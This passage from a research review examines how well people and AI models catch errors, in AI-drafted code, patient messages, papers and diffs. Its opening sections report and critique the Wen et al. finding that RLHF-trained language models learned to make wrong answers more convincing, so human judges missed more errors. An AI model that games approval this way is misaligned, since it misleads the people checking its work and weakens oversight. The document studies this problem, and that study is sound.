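After training, the miss rate (the share of wrong outputs that people accepted) rose by 18 to 24 percentage points. Wen and colleagues calculated it only from questions that the model got wrong both before and after training, so the increase doesn't come from a change in the questions. The models' accuracy barely improved. People may also have rejected fewer correct outputs, but any such gain didn't make up for the extra misses, because the total share of wrong verdicts rose too.

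The judges seem to have tried at least as hard after the model was trained. In the reading task, they used the full three minutes both before and after. In the programming task, they spent slightly longer on the trained model's programs (558 seconds on average, compared with 540 before training) and tested them on slightly more inputs. This is good evidence that the errors themselves had become harder to notice.

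The judges' comments and the outputs suggest why. Before training, the reading model's arguments sometimes supported one answer and then switched to the other, which helped judges spot the error. After training, its arguments were more consistent and its invented evidence was more convincing. The trained programming model wrote more tangled code, so people relied more on running it. The code also had fewer of the mistakes that people looked for first, such as reading past the end of a list.

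Some of the trained model's wrong programs passed every test the judges wrote. In one example, the program from after training passed all of the judge's tests but only 27% of the full set of tests for the problem. The program from before training passed 58% of the full set but failed the judge's first test.

### Why approval leaves hidden errors behind

This can happen without the model intending to deceive anyone. Suppose a reviewer checks vacation functions like the one in the first section by trying a request for 3 days and a request for 12. The reviewer rejects any function that gets either one wrong, so training on the reviewer's verdicts makes such functions rarer. But a function that passes both tests and mishandles a request for −5 days is approved just like a correct one, so the training doesn't discourage that error.

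The errors that remain are therefore mostly of the kind this reviewer doesn't check for. The reviewer misses a larger share of them, despite working just as carefully and being no worse at catching any particular error. Much the same happens when someone keeps the most convincing of several drafts.

The miss rate can rise without more errors getting through. If training removes the errors people notice and adds no new ones, the total falls and the reviewer passes no more flawed work than before. *Artificial Intelligence in Medical Writing*, a commentary, predicts that better AI models will make fewer obvious errors but more that readers don't recognize. In the experiment by Wen and colleagues, however, training barely reduced the number of wrong outputs, and people accepted more of them.

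How often a model's errors mislead people also depends on what its training rewards. When Wen and colleagues rewarded their models for being correct instead of for winning approval, the models became more accurate, and their remaining errors misled people far less often.

### A challenge to the training experiment

In *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?* (ICLR Blogposts), Chandna, Fluri and Carroll argue that faults in the training setup may have produced much of this effect. In the reading task, the software cut the passages so short that in about 87% of cases the model answering the questions couldn't have worked out the answer. The model that predicted people's ratings never saw the passage. The answering model therefore had no way to learn which answers were correct and could only learn to sound convincing.

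Chandna and colleagues repeated the training for one of the three setups, which was based on chatbot users' preferences. They used a newer model, gave both models the full passage and made a few smaller changes. Accuracy rose from 49% to 72%, whereas in the original experiment it had stayed near 50%.

When the researchers kept the newer model and shortened the passages again, accuracy stayed close to chance but no longer fell as the predicted ratings rose. So the shortened passages don't fully explain the original result, which also depended on the older model or on another detail of the setup.

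The programming task had a milder version of the problem. The software cut off about a third of the problem descriptions and limited program length, which could itself have encouraged dense, hard-to-read code. Chandna and colleagues didn't rerun this task.

Wen and colleagues told their critics that the limits were deliberate, because people who rate AI outputs often have limited information too. The critics replied that the original paper doesn't mention these limits, and that anyone training a real model would try to avoid them.

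This criticism doesn't undermine the human results, which Chandna and colleagues didn't try to repeat. People did accept more wrong outputs after the AI was trained, and they showed no sign of trying less hard. But the criticism does call into question how often ordinary training has this effect and how large the effect is. Chandna and colleagues accept that training on human feedback can reward misleading answers, and say this has already happened in products trained on users' reactions. Still, it isn't safe to assume that training current models raises miss rates by 18 to 24 points.

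### Doctors checking AI-drafted messages

Many hospitals now use AI to draft replies to patients' messages, and doctors check the drafts before sending them. PcMED Project's *Do Physicians Correctly Identify Errors in AI Generated Responses* summarizes a 2025 simulation of this by Biro and colleagues. Twenty primary-care doctors checked 18 AI-drafted replies, four of which contained an error. On average, the doctors failed to correct 66.6% of the flawed drafts. Only one doctor corrected all four.

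The four errors were quite different, according to Medical Economics' *Pros and cons of AI patient portal messages*. One draft misspelled a medication's name, another gave outdated advice about COVID-19 vaccines, and a third missed urgent signs of a possible blood clot. The fourth treated a child's symptoms as a stomach bug when they pointed to diabetic ketoacidosis, a dangerous complication of diabetes. At least 13 of the 20 doctors missed each error.

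Trust in the AI may have contributed. After the test, 90% of the doctors said they trusted the AI's performance, and 75% said the drafts were safe to use. Biro and colleagues suggest that the doctors became less vigilant because most of the drafts were sound.

But some of the doctors who left an error in place must have read at least part of the draft, because they changed something else in it. Between 35% and 45% of the doctors sent each flawed draft unchanged, while at least 65% left its error in place, so at least a fifth edited the draft without correcting the error.

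Every draft in the test came from an AI model, so we can't tell whether the doctors would have caught more errors in a colleague's drafts. The 66.6% is also a rough figure, because the test had only 20 doctors and four errors. It is close to the share of major errors that journal reviewers miss, but the two tasks are too different for the similarity to mean much.

Doctors may also use AI drafts more selectively in real clinics. *Utilization of Generative AI-drafted Responses for Managing Patient-Provider Communication* (2025) examined records from 75 clinicians at a New York health system, who used only 19.4% of the drafts. The system drafted a reply to every message, including many that nobody answered, so the clinicians did not necessarily find fault with every draft they left unused. *A scoping review of studies on secure messaging through patient portals* found that clinicians in several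 other trials also used few drafts and almost always needed to edit those they used.

People can catch most machine errors under the right conditions. *For the record*, a review of research on automated clinical notes, reports that human checking reduced clinically significant errors in speech-recognition notes from 63.6% to 7.8%. A misheard word often makes a sentence look odd, and the checker may remember what was said. Omissions may be especially hard to spot, according to the review. For example, an AI-drafted reply that leaves out an urgent warning can still read well.

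### When people defer to a wrong suggestion

An experiment with radiologists shows that trust can lead people to accept errors even when no fluent text is involved. In the experiment, described in *Augmentation or erosion*, 27 radiologists read 50 mammograms and assigned each to a standard category of suspicion for cancer. Before deciding, they saw a suggested category that they believed came from a new AI system. The first ten suggestions were all correct, to make the system seem reliable, but 12 of the next 40 were wrong.

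The least experienced radiologists chose the right category for 79.7% of the mammograms when the suggestion was correct and 19.8% when it was wrong. For the most experienced, the figures were 82.3% and 45.5%. These drops overstate the harm from wrong suggestions if correct ones improved the radiologists' accuracy. Each suggestion was only a category, so polished writing can't explain why the radiologists accepted wrong ones.

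Some of the doctors who missed errors in patient messages may have deferred in a similar way. If a draft suggests a stomach bug, the doctor reads that diagnosis before considering the symptoms independently.

### Do reviewers read AI-written code less closely?

In *Same Scrutiny, More Time* (Khojah, Gomes de Oliveira Neto and colleagues, 2026), programmers spent more time on code that they believed an AI model wrote, whereas they should have spent less if trust made them careless. The researchers tracked the eyes of 32 software practitioners as they reviewed four Python files of about 77 lines each. People had written all of the code before ChatGPT existed, but some sections were labeled as AI-generated. Each section had the label for some participants but not for others.

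Participants looked at the labeled code for longer, up to 60% longer for more complex sections. Their eyes moved in jumps of about the same length for both kinds of code, which suggests that they didn't skip over more of the labeled code. In interviews afterwards, 20 of the 32 said they judged both kinds by the same criteria.

The extra time may have had causes other than suspicion. The researchers highlighted the labeled sections on the screen, which could attract attention whatever the label said. The label also included the instruction that had supposedly produced the code, and 14 participants used it in their review. Comparing code with an instruction takes time, though it could help a reviewer notice that something is missing.

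The files contained planted bugs, but Khojah and colleagues told participants beforehand that nobody would assess their performance, and didn't measure how many bugs they found. It's therefore unclear whether looking longer led to more catches. In an earlier experiment they cite, people who believed a program had produced a change spent less of their time on the code and more on its tests. A stronger experiment would plant the same bugs in AI-written and human-written code, label half of each as AI-written, and count the bugs participants catch. This would separate the effect of the code from the effect of the label.

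### The growing volume of code

Reviewers at work may pay less attention to each line because there is more code to read. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (Bodkin, Sokhansanj and Hadfield, 2026) examined code changes from more than 2,000 GitHub projects, many of them run by AI developers. Between early 2024 and mid-2026, the amount of code that regular contributors submitted rose by a median of 183%.

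Over the same period, the number of comments that human reviewers wrote per thousand lines fell to 36% of its early-2024 level for changes with signs of AI use, and to 46% for other changes. We would expect roughly these figures if reviewers wrote about as many comments as before but spread them over almost three times as much code.

Reviewers also wrote fewer comments on changes without signs of AI use, which makes workload a more likely explanation than distrust of AI or overconfidence in it. However, some of these changes probably contained AI-written code that the researchers couldn't detect. Reviewers would also write fewer comments if the code had fewer visible faults, or if an AI reviewer had already pointed them out.

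People still review most changes. Someone other than the author reviewed about 80% of the changes without signs of AI use, the same share as in early 2024. The rate for AI-assisted changes was typically about eight percentage points lower, but this gap disappeared when Bodkin and colleagues gave each contributor equal weight. The review rate fell from about 50% to below 30% for accounts that submitted hundreds of changes per quarter, often with automated tools.

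Other data from GitHub show human review becoming more common. *3100 Opinions on Code Review in an AI World* (Agarwal, Miller and colleagues, 2026) examined code changes written by AI agents, which can prepare a whole change on their own. In mid-2025, more than half of the agent-written changes that projects accepted had received no human review. By early 2026, that share had fallen to about 14%, close to the rate for changes written by people.

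However, these reviews were often less independent. For 40.1% of the agent-written changes, the only person who checked the work was the developer who had asked the agent to write it. The corresponding figure for human-written changes was 21.5%. Agarwal and colleagues found that agent-written changes had more independent review than human-written ones if they counted this developer as a reviewer, but less if they counted the developer as the author. They also cite a study in which individual reviewers approved more agent-written changes and commented less over time. Review can therefore become more common while each reviewer becomes less thorough.

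A LeadDev survey of 377 engineers and managers suggests that many developers approve AI-written code without fully understanding it (Kerner 2026, *Nearly half of surveyed engineers and leaders say the AI agents that...*). The survey was sponsored by CodeRabbit, which sells AI code-review software and has an interest in showing that human reviewers are struggling. Of the respondents, 82% said developers still manually review most or all AI-written code before accepting it. But 58% said they understood what the code was meant to do without understanding every detail, and only 26% were very confident that they understood AI-written changes as thoroughly as human-written ones.

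In a survey of more than 1,100 developers by Sonar, another company that sells code-checking software, only 48% said they always checked AI-written code before adding it to a project, and 38% said reviewing it took more effort than reviewing a colleague's code. These answers are self-reported and don't measure how many bugs developers miss. The purpose of the vacation function is obvious, but knowing only that wouldn't help a reviewer notice that the check for negative numbers is missing.

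## Does comparing two versions reveal the difference?

Readers often miss a changed word between two versions of a text, even when they are looking for changes. Software that marks the differences largely solves this problem when there are few of them, but it helps much less when the versions also differ in dozens of harmless ways. Either way, the reader still has to work out which version is right.

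### Comparing from memory

Someone who reads two drafts in turn has to compare the second with their memory of the first. In 2004, Sturt, Sanford and colleagues tested how well people do this. Participants read a short passage, the screen went blank, and the passage appeared again with one word changed. In a passage about an arrest, for example, "the man with the hat" became either "the man with the cap" or "the man with the dog".

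According to the summary in *Hungarian Structural Focus* (Káldi, Szöllösi and Babarczy, 2021), people usually noticed when the new word had an unrelated meaning. They noticed a word with a similar meaning less often, unless the original was in *focus*, meaning that the passage had drawn attention to it. The arrest passage could do this by first saying that everybody was wondering which man had got into trouble, so that the hat helped to answer a question the reader already had in mind.

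A follow-up experiment measured how much focus matters. Thirty-two students at the University of Glasgow each read 56 three-sentence passages twice, with a half-second break between readings. In half of the passages, a word changed for the second reading. In the passages the researchers analyzed, the new word always had a similar meaning, such as "puppy" for "kitten". The last column of the table gives the students' sensitivity, calculated from the average rates.

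| Word in focus? | Changes missed | False alarms | d′ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yes | 22% | 16% | 1.8 |
| No | 34% | 21% | 1.2 |

Focus seems to have helped students tell changed passages from unchanged ones, since they missed fewer changes without raising more false alarms. But they still missed more than a fifth of the changes to words in focus and about a third of the others, even though they knew a word might change and had read the original only moments before. However, they could read each version only once, at their normal pace.

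On the first reading, the students spent about the same time on the word whether or not it was in focus, so the effect of focus didn't come simply from looking longer. The researchers think focus makes people remember a word's meaning more precisely. A reader who remembers only that the man wore something on his head won't find anything wrong with "cap".

Using a spoken version of the task, Sanford found evidence that emphasizing part of a sentence strengthens memory for that part and weakens memory for the rest. If this also holds for longer documents, readers should be better at noticing a change to a report's main claim than a change to a qualification in the middle of a paragraph.

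Not every experiment has found these effects. In *Change detection*, people who read pairs of single sentences in English noticed nearly all the changes, whether or not the word was in focus. Focus mattered for bilingual readers who saw the second sentence in French. In the experiments by Káldi and colleagues, Hungarian readers remembered words in focus better immediately after a story but not two minutes later. Focus made no difference to how well they recognized replacements immediately, and it seemed to make their memory for replacements worse after the delay. So the effect of focus depends on the task. Readers may do well with single sentences because they can remember them almost word for word, which nobody can do with a 40-page report.

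### Why a change doesn't catch the eye

Experiments with pictures help explain why people overlook differences that are obvious once someone points them out, a failure psychologists call *change blindness*. Rensink, O'Regan and Clark (1997), in *To See or Not to See*, showed people a photograph that kept alternating with an altered copy. When the two pictures followed each other directly, people found the change in 0.9 seconds on average. When a blank screen appeared between the pictures for less than a tenth of a second, people took 10.9 seconds to find changes in the less interesting parts and 4.7 seconds in the more interesting parts.

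A sudden change normally looks like movement, which draws attention to the right place. The blank screen makes the whole picture flicker and hides that signal, so people have to search the picture piece by piece. They found the change much faster when a word on the screen identified the object to watch, so the objects themselves were not hard to see.

Two documents side by side don't produce this signal either, because the reader's eyes have to jump from one to the other. Flipping instantly between two pages with the same layout might make a changed word flicker, but a longer or shorter word also shifts the text after it.

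### Defending the version you didn't choose

People can also fail to notice that they have been given the option they rejected, which psychologists call *choice blindness*. *Manipulation Detection and Preference Alterations in a Choice Blindness Paradigm* (Taya, Gupta and colleagues, 2014) describes the usual experiment. Participants choose between two options, and the researchers secretly replace the chosen one with the other. Participants often don't notice, and then explain why they chose the option they had turned down. In an experiment with jam and tea, missing the swap had no effect on people's confidence in their choice.

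In *Lifting the Veil of Morality*, Hall, Johansson and Strandberg (2012) adapted the experiment to written statements. They asked 160 people in a park to rate their agreement with 12 moral statements on a scale from 1 to 9. A strip of paper then came away from the questionnaire, revealing two statements that meant the opposite of the originals. In one, mass surveillance of email and internet traffic "ought to be forbidden" had become "ought to be permitted". Each person then read some of the statements aloud and explained their ratings.

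Participants missed about 53% of these reversals. The researchers counted a reversal as caught even if the participant thought they had misread the statement, or said only afterwards that something had felt wrong. Even so, 69% of participants missed at least one of their two reversals, and 53% argued clearly for the opposite of their original opinion at least once. Participants with stronger opinions on a statement were more likely to notice its reversal, but they still missed 31% of reversals of statements they had given the most extreme rating possible.

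*Self-delivered misinformation* reports a similar experiment in which researchers altered 161 answers given by 54 people. Participants failed to correct 39% of the altered answers, and 72% of participants overlooked at least one.

These experiments come closer than the proofreading studies to testing whether people notice a reversed meaning, such as one caused by a missing "not". But they probably overstate how often a careful reader would miss one. The participants weren't looking for changes and couldn't see the original statements, and some may not have had firm opinions on the subject.

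They do suggest that a good explanation is weak evidence of a careful comparison. A manager who prefers one of two AI-written contracts but receives the other by mistake might give convincing reasons for signing the wrong one.

### What a diff does

With a *diff*, the reader does not have to remember the first version. The software finds the lines the two versions share and marks the others as removed or added.

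Suppose two AI-written programs for managing vacation have 400 lines each and differ in one operator. A diff would show this, along with a few unchanged lines for context:

```
 def approve(days, balance):
-    if days > 0 and days <= balance:
+    if days > 0 and days < balance:
         return balance - days
     return balance
```

The minus sign marks a line from the first version, and the plus sign marks its replacement. The first version lets an employee with 10 days left take all 10, but the second rejects that request and allows at most 9.

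Someone comparing the programs by eye might have to check 400 pairs of lines to find this difference, but the diff leaves only one pair to check. This prevents most search errors, in which the reader never looks at the right place. The reader can still make recognition and decision errors, because they can look at the two lines and not see why the missing equals sign matters.

Now suppose that the second program also uses different names and puts its functions in a different order. The diff might show the original function near the top and its counterpart 200 lines further down:

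```
-def approve(days, balance):
-    if days > 0 and days <= balance:
-        return balance - days
-    return balance
 ...
+def approve(requested, remaining):
+    if requested > 0 and requested < remaining:
+        return remaining - requested
+    return remaining
```

All four lines now appear as both removed and added, although only one of them behaves differently. If renaming or reordering affects 60 lines of the program, the diff marks 120 lines, 60 from each version, and the difference that matters is in one of those 60 pairs. Highlighting the individual words that changed doesn't help much, because it also highlights the new names. The reader also has to match each removed line with its replacement, which may be several screens away, and so compares from memory again.

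The same thing happens with prose. If two reports differ only in that one says "found evidence of fraud" and the other "found no evidence of fraud", a diff marks just the word "no". If an AI model has also rephrased every paragraph, the diff marks most of the document, and the "no" is easy to overlook.

### Real changes mixed with harmless ones

Programmers often have to review harmless and consequential changes together. *Refactoring* means rewriting code without changing its behavior, for example by renaming variables or moving functions. *Untangling Fine-Grained Code Changes* (Dias, Bacchelli and colleagues, 2015) describes how developers often bundle unrelated work, such as a refactoring and a bug fix, into one *tangled* change, which makes the change harder to review.

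Separating the two kinds of change might therefore help reviewers find more bugs. *The effects of change decomposition on code review* (di Biase, Bruntink and colleagues, 2019) tested this with 28 professional developers and graduate students. They reviewed a change of about 100 lines to a small arcade game, which gave one enemy a new behavior and refactored some code that all the enemies shared. The researchers planted three bugs in the change. Half of the participants reviewed everything together, and the other half reviewed the new behavior and the refactoring separately.

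| | Mixed together | Reviewed separately |
|---|---|---|
| Bugs caught, out of a possible 42 | 20 | 17 |
| Miss rate | 52% | 60% |
| False alarms | 6 | 1 |
| Suggested improvements | 7 | 19 |
| Median review time | 14 minutes | 13 minutes |

Reviewers who saw the changes separately found slightly fewer bugs than those who saw them mixed together, though the difference could easily be due to chance. They also raised fewer false alarms, and this difference was statistically significant. One false alarm in the mixed group came from a reviewer who thought only one part of the program used a certain function, when several did.

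The reduction in false alarms is uncertain because there were only seven in total, and one researcher decided whether each comment was a false alarm or a suggested improvement. Reviewers of the separated changes made more suggestions, so classifying a few borderline comments differently could have affected the result.

Di Biase and colleagues wanted to check an earlier experiment that had more encouraging results. In that experiment, eighteen computer science students answered questions about code changes that combined several pieces of work. They scored 7.9 on average when the changes were organized by file and 9.4 when they were organized by purpose, and took about the same time either way. But the questions tested whether students understood the changes, and someone can understand what a change is for without noticing a bug in it.

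Neither experiment closely resembles the 60-pair example. The arcade-game change was short enough to read in full in 15 minutes, so the bugs weren't hidden among many harmless lines. Reviewers miss more bugs in long changes, so a consequential difference is plausibly harder to find among many harmless ones, but these experiments haven't shown that.

*Deciphering refactoring branch dynamics in modern code review* examined 2,154 reviews from the open-source Qt projects and found that reviews took significantly less time when the refactoring was in its own branch. Reviewers may have finished sooner because these changes were simpler or because they read them less carefully, and the study doesn't show whether they caught more bugs.

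### Tools that filter out harmless differences

Some review tools try to recognize refactoring and separate it from other changes. *Refactoring-aware code review* (Ge, Sarkar and colleagues, 2017) describes a tool that lets developers view either the refactoring or the other changes. Another tool, *RAID* (2021), adds information about refactoring to the diffs on GitHub. When code had only moved, RAID reduced the median number of lines to review from 14.5 to 2. When a programmer had moved lines from one function into a new one, the median fell from 113 to 55.

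Eight professional developers used *RAID* for three months, and the researchers concluded that it reduced the effort of reviewing refactoring. The study wasn't a controlled experiment, so we don't know whether the developers missed fewer bugs.

A tool like this could make the vacation programs much easier to compare if it recognized the new names and order and left only the changed operator for the reader to check. But it might also treat the whole function as renamed and moved, and hide the changed operator too. Automatic sorting makes mistakes. The program Dias and colleagues built to separate unrelated changes had an average success rate of 75%, though its median was 91%.

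Programmers also make mistakes when they refactor by hand, so a change meant to be harmless may alter what the program does. *Understanding Code Change with Micro-Changes* (2024) describes RefDistiller, a tool that checks manual refactoring for missing or extra edits that could have this effect. It also notes that many code changes don't fit any recognized type of refactoring, so tools that detect refactorings can't simplify them.

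### What the diff leaves to the reader

Even a perfect diff doesn't show which version is correct. In the vacation example, `<=` is right if employees may use their whole balance, and `<` is right if the company requires them to keep at least one day in reserve. Both rules are reasonable, so the reader needs to know or look up which one the company follows, much as Basili and Selby's code readers compared each program with its specification.

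A diff can also draw attention away from the lines that are wrong. Suppose one version of a program changes a function to take a column's new position before its old one, but doesn't update the code that calls it. The diff marks the function, which is fine by itself. The calls are now wrong, but the diff doesn't mark them because their text hasn't changed.

If both versions have the same flaw, comparing them won't reveal it. Two programs that both lack a check for negative vacation days may differ in many other places, but the diff won't show that the check is missing. This could easily happen with two proposals from the same AI model if the model misunderstood the instructions the same way both times.

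The developers in the vacation study had a diff too, and most of those who received the unchecked quantity still missed it.

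## What lowers the miss rate, and by how much?

Telling reviewers which kind of flaw to look for can roughly halve their misses, with little extra effort. A second reader also helps, but extra readers tend to overlook the same hard errors as the first. The best AI reviewers now catch most of the known bugs in code, though some also reject a lot of sound work. Tests and formal proofs can rule out an error, but only if someone has written down what the program should do.

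### Telling reviewers what to look for

In *Less is More*, the security experiment mentioned earlier, 150 developers reviewed a 160-line change that let people register for a website. The change had two flaws. When the database reported an error, the program copied the user's private details into a log file. It also protected passwords with MD5, an outdated method that attackers can break.

The researchers randomly divided the developers into four groups. One group received no special instructions, and the other three had to look for security problems. One of these three also had a general checklist with 22 questions, and another had a shorter one whose seven questions all applied to this change. Both checklists covered the two flaws.

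| Instructions | Reviewers | Missed the log flaw | Missed the MD5 flaw |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 33 | 97% | 79% |
| Look for security problems | 41 | 54% | 39% |
| The same, with 22 questions | 35 | 54% | 43% |
| The same, with seven questions | 41 | 54% | 32% |

(The paper says that 61% of the last group found the MD5 flaw, but its counts, 28 of 41, give 68%.)

The instruction made most of the difference. The checklists had no statistically significant further effect, even though some of their questions concerned the exact flaws in the code. Reviewers who missed the MD5 flaw most often said they lacked the knowledge, and a question about password protection doesn't provide it. One participant with a checklist had considered MD5 during the review and judged it a good choice. A few others read the checklist only after finishing, or ignored it.

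Instructions help less with a flaw that reviewers can't recognize on sight. In the vacation study, warning reviewers about a vulnerability helped much less with the unchecked quantity than with the SQL flaw.

Every copy of the registration code contained both flaws, and the researchers didn't report the number of false alarms, so we can't tell how much of the improvement came from people being more willing to report problems. The researchers had also removed any other bugs they knew of, so the experiment couldn't show whether people who focus on security miss more bugs of other kinds.

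Changing what reviewers read first may help them catch more of some errors but fewer of others. In *Test-Driven Code Review* (2019), Spadini, Palomba and colleagues had 92 developers review changes to a small open-source project. Some changes included both the main program and its tests, short programs that run the code and check the results. Developers who saw the tests first found 40% of the bugs in the tests, compared with 17% for those who saw the main program first. But they found only 8% of the maintainability problems in the main program, such as misleading names, compared with 21%. They also found 28% of the main program's bugs, compared with 33%, though that difference could be due to chance. Seeing the tests first mostly shifted developers' attention, so this kind of guidance is most useful when somebody already knows which errors would do the most damage.

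### Adding readers

If each reader has a probability *m* of missing an error, and one reader's misses are unrelated to another's, then the probability that *k* readers all miss it is *m*ᵏ. Three such readers who each miss 50% of the errors would together miss 12.5%.

But some errors are harder than others. Say that half are easy, with a miss rate of 0.1, and half are hard, with a miss rate of 0.9. One reader still misses 50% on average, but three readers now miss

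(0.1³ + 0.9³) / 2 = (0.001 + 0.729) / 2 = 36.5%.

| Readers | Missed if all errors are equally hard | Missed if half are easy and half hard |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50% | 50% |
| 2 | 25% | 41% |
| 3 | 12.5% | 36.5% |
| 5 | 3.1% | 29.5% |
| 10 | 0.1% | 17.4% |

In the second case, the later readers mostly find the easy errors again. Nearly all the remaining errors are hard, and each new reader has only a one in ten chance of catching each one. Statisticians call such misses *correlated*, because a reader is more likely to miss an error that an earlier reader missed. The students who inspected a spreadsheet in groups of three showed this pattern.

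A team may also lose some of its members' findings when combining them. *An Experiment to Assess the Cost-Benefits of Code Inspections* (Porter, Siy and colleagues, 1997) followed 88 inspections over 18 months at Lucent Technologies, where developers were writing software for telephone switches. The researchers randomly chose whether one, two or four people would review each piece of code, which averaged about 300 lines. The reviewers read the code separately and then met to agree on a list of defects.

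Teams of two found more defects than single reviewers. Teams of four took significantly more working time than teams of two but found no more defects. Splitting four reviewers into two separate pairs didn't help either.

Correlated misses don't explain this well, because reviewers rarely found the same defects before the meeting. The median overlap was zero in teams of both sizes. If four people all find different defects, they should find about twice as many as two people. Porter and colleagues suspected that the meetings were partly responsible, because teams of four rejected a larger share of the problems their members reported, possibly including real defects. If so, a large team would do better to keep every reported problem until someone has checked it against the code.

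The experiment was also small, with 13 inspections by a team of four and seven by a single reviewer. The researchers compared defects found per thousand lines because nobody knew how many defects the code contained.

### Estimating how many errors remain

The overlap between the errors two readers find can be used to roughly estimate how many errors both missed. This method, called *capture–recapture*, comes from biology. To estimate the number of fish in a lake, researchers catch some, mark them, release them, and see what share of the next catch is marked.

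Suppose one reader finds 12 errors and another finds 10, with 8 in common. The second reader found 8 of the first reader's 12, or two-thirds. If that reader also found two-thirds of all the errors, then the 10 they caught imply a total of 15:

12 × 10 / 8 = 15.

Between them, the readers have found 14 different errors (12 + 10 − 8), so about one should remain.

This calculation assumes that all errors are equally easy to find. Take a document with 100 errors, half easy and half hard as before. Each reader finds about 45 easy errors and 5 hard ones, for a total of 50. About 41 of these are found by both readers, and almost all of those are easy. The formula gives 50 × 50 / 41, or about 61 errors in the document. The readers have found 59 different errors between them, so by this estimate about two remain, when the true number is 41.

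The estimate can also be too high if the readers find few of the same errors, for example because they split the document between them or look for different kinds of error. Porter and colleagues tried the method and gave it up, partly because their reviewers often found no defects in common, which makes the formula divide by zero.

Two readers whose lists largely agree may therefore have found nearly everything, or only the easy errors. The lists alone can't show which.

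### Giving people an AI review

If a person and an AI model overlook different errors, using both should lower the miss rate, but the result depends on how the person uses the AI's review. In *Deep Learning-based Code Reviews*, Tufano, Martin-Lopez and colleagues (2024) planted 48 problems in programs of 75 to 528 lines and analyzed 72 reviews of those programs by 29 developers. Most of the problems concerned maintainability, such as duplicated code, and the rest were functional bugs.

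The developers did a third of the reviews alone. For another third, they started from a review by GPT-4, a 2023 model far weaker than current ones. For the rest, they started from a review that named every planted problem. The researchers had written these reviews themselves but told the developers they came from an AI tool.

Developers working alone found a median of 50% of the planted problems. Those who started from GPT-4's review also found a median of 50%, although the review itself named 42% on average. If they had searched as thoroughly as the developers working alone, and their misses had been unrelated to GPT-4's, they would have found about 71%. They added very little to the review, much like the contractors who worked from CriticGPT's reviews.

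Developers who started from GPT-4's review seem to have concentrated on the lines it had pointed out. Across all their reviews, they commented on 371 different lines, compared with 484 for developers working alone. The reviews written with GPT-4's help mentioned more problems, 11.8 on average compared with 7.7, but the additional ones were mostly minor. The help saved no time and didn't make the developers more confident.

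Developers kept 89% of the problems GPT-4 raised. Those who started from the complete review kept nearly all of it, and so typically reported every planted problem. The main weakness was therefore the problems GPT-4's review left out, such as a function in one program that converted numbers to hexadecimal using base 8 instead of 16. The complete reviews contained no deliberate false alarms, so we don't know whether the developers would have rejected one.

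A current model would identify more of the problems, which should raise the total found. But people might still stop searching for the rest, especially if they trust a better model more. Tufano and colleagues suggest showing the AI's review only after the person has finished their own. They didn't test this, but it would at least prevent the AI's comments from influencing the person's first reading.

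### AI reviewers of code

AI code reviewers have improved quickly. Yang, He and colleagues (2026), in *(When) Should a Software Factory be Lights-off?*, tested them on 1,000 changes to open-source projects, each of which had introduced a bug that people later found and fixed. A bug counted as caught only if one of the model's five top-ranked comments identified it. The best model available in February 2026 caught 47.7% of the bugs. By July, the best model, Claude Opus 5, caught 71.9%. Each of its reviews cost about $3 and took about ten minutes.

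Human reviewers had caught the bug in half of the changes before the project accepted the code, and had missed it in the other half. Claude Opus 5 caught 79.6% of the bugs that the reviewers had caught and 64.2% of those they had missed, so bugs that were hard for people also tended to be hard for the model. Adding the model to the human reviews would have raised the share of bugs caught from 50% to 82.1%. We would expect 86% if their misses were unrelated, so the correlation is modest.

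The researchers chose equal numbers of the two kinds of bugs, and the data leave out bugs that nobody has discovered yet, so the even split doesn't mean that human reviewers miss half of all bugs.

The models did better when a bug was visible in the changed lines than when finding it required knowledge of the rest of the project. When Yang and colleagues repeated the test on two large private projects at one company, performance fell by up to 25.5%. In the private projects, 23% of the bugs were visible in the changed lines, compared with 46% in the open-source projects.

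Improving the instructions was also cheaper than adding reviewers when the reviewers were AI models. Encouraging a model to explore more widely improved detection by up to 5.8% and cost 10% more, while using several agents improved it by 4.7% and cost more than five times as much.

Yang and colleagues didn't measure how often the models complained about sound code. Three other studies did:

| Study | What the models reviewed | Flawed items missed | Sound items rejected |
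|---|---|---|---|
| Farrag | Short Python and Java programs | 1% | 4% |
| Mahmud | Hardware designs | At most 3.5% for 11 of 12 models | 2% to 59% |
| *A semi-autonomous multi-agent pipeline* | Changes to scientific code | 2% to 34% | 0% to 58% |

In *What Do Explanations and Fixes Add to LLM Code Review?*, Farrag (2026) had six models judge programs against written requirements. The averages in the table correspond to a d′ of about 4.1, which is very high, but the programs were short and the models were told what each one should do. When the models also had to explain their verdicts and propose fixes, they rejected 5.9% of the correct programs instead of 3.7%.

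Before Farrag examined the rejected programs more closely and found that many were wrong, the models seemed to reject many more correct programs, 10.6% on average. The study found defects in 79 programs that had passed its initial checks, including some errors that the benchmarks' creators had missed. The corrected figures may overstate the models' accuracy, because Farrag searched mainly among rejected programs, and any undiscovered defects in accepted programs would count as additional misses.

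Acting on a false alarm can break working code. Of 121 fixes that the models proposed for correct programs, 35 failed the tests or didn't run.

*RTLReviewBench* (Mahmud, 2026) tested twelve models on 114 pairs of hardware designs, one correct and one buggy. Across all the models, there were more than five false rejections for every missed bug. Asking a model several times and taking the majority verdict didn't help, as we would expect if it tends to make the same mistake each time.

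Most of the buggy designs were real failures by AI models that write code. When Mahmud planted bugs in the same designs instead, the reviewing models missed far fewer. Tests with planted bugs may therefore overstate how well AI reviewers would check AI-written code.

The third study, *A semi-autonomous multi-agent pipeline for high-energy astrophysics research with enforced provenance* (2026), describes a system in which AI models write and check scientific software. The researchers planted 65 defects and submitted 69 sound changes. Automatic checks stopped 18 of the defects, leaving 47 for an AI reviewer. Of the models tried as reviewer, the one that caught the most defects (46) also rejected the most sound changes (40). Its d′ was only about 1.8. The researchers chose it anyway because they considered the extra reviews worthwhile. Most of its objections to the sound changes named real weaknesses,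 usually inadequate tests, so counting all 40 rejections as false alarms somewhat overstates its errors.

### AI reviewers of papers and legal documents

AI models also find more errors in scientific papers than they did a year ago. For *FLAWS*, Xi, Rao and colleagues (2025) created 713 altered versions of machine-learning papers, each with an error that undermined a main claim. GPT-5, the best of the five models tested, located 39.1% of the errors when it could name ten suspicious passages per paper.

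By November 2026, the best systems in *Auditing AI peer reviewers* caught 71% of the planted errors in astrophysics papers and 81% in machine-learning papers. The best system in Litvak's test caught 71 of 100 errors in psychology papers, and the worst caught 30. These studies used different papers and errors, so comparing their results doesn't measure progress exactly.

In the experiments described earlier, journal reviewers reported only a quarter to a third of the major errors. The best AI systems probably catch more planted errors than a typical reviewer. But the reviewers also had to judge whether a paper was worth publishing, and Litvak didn't count false alarms.

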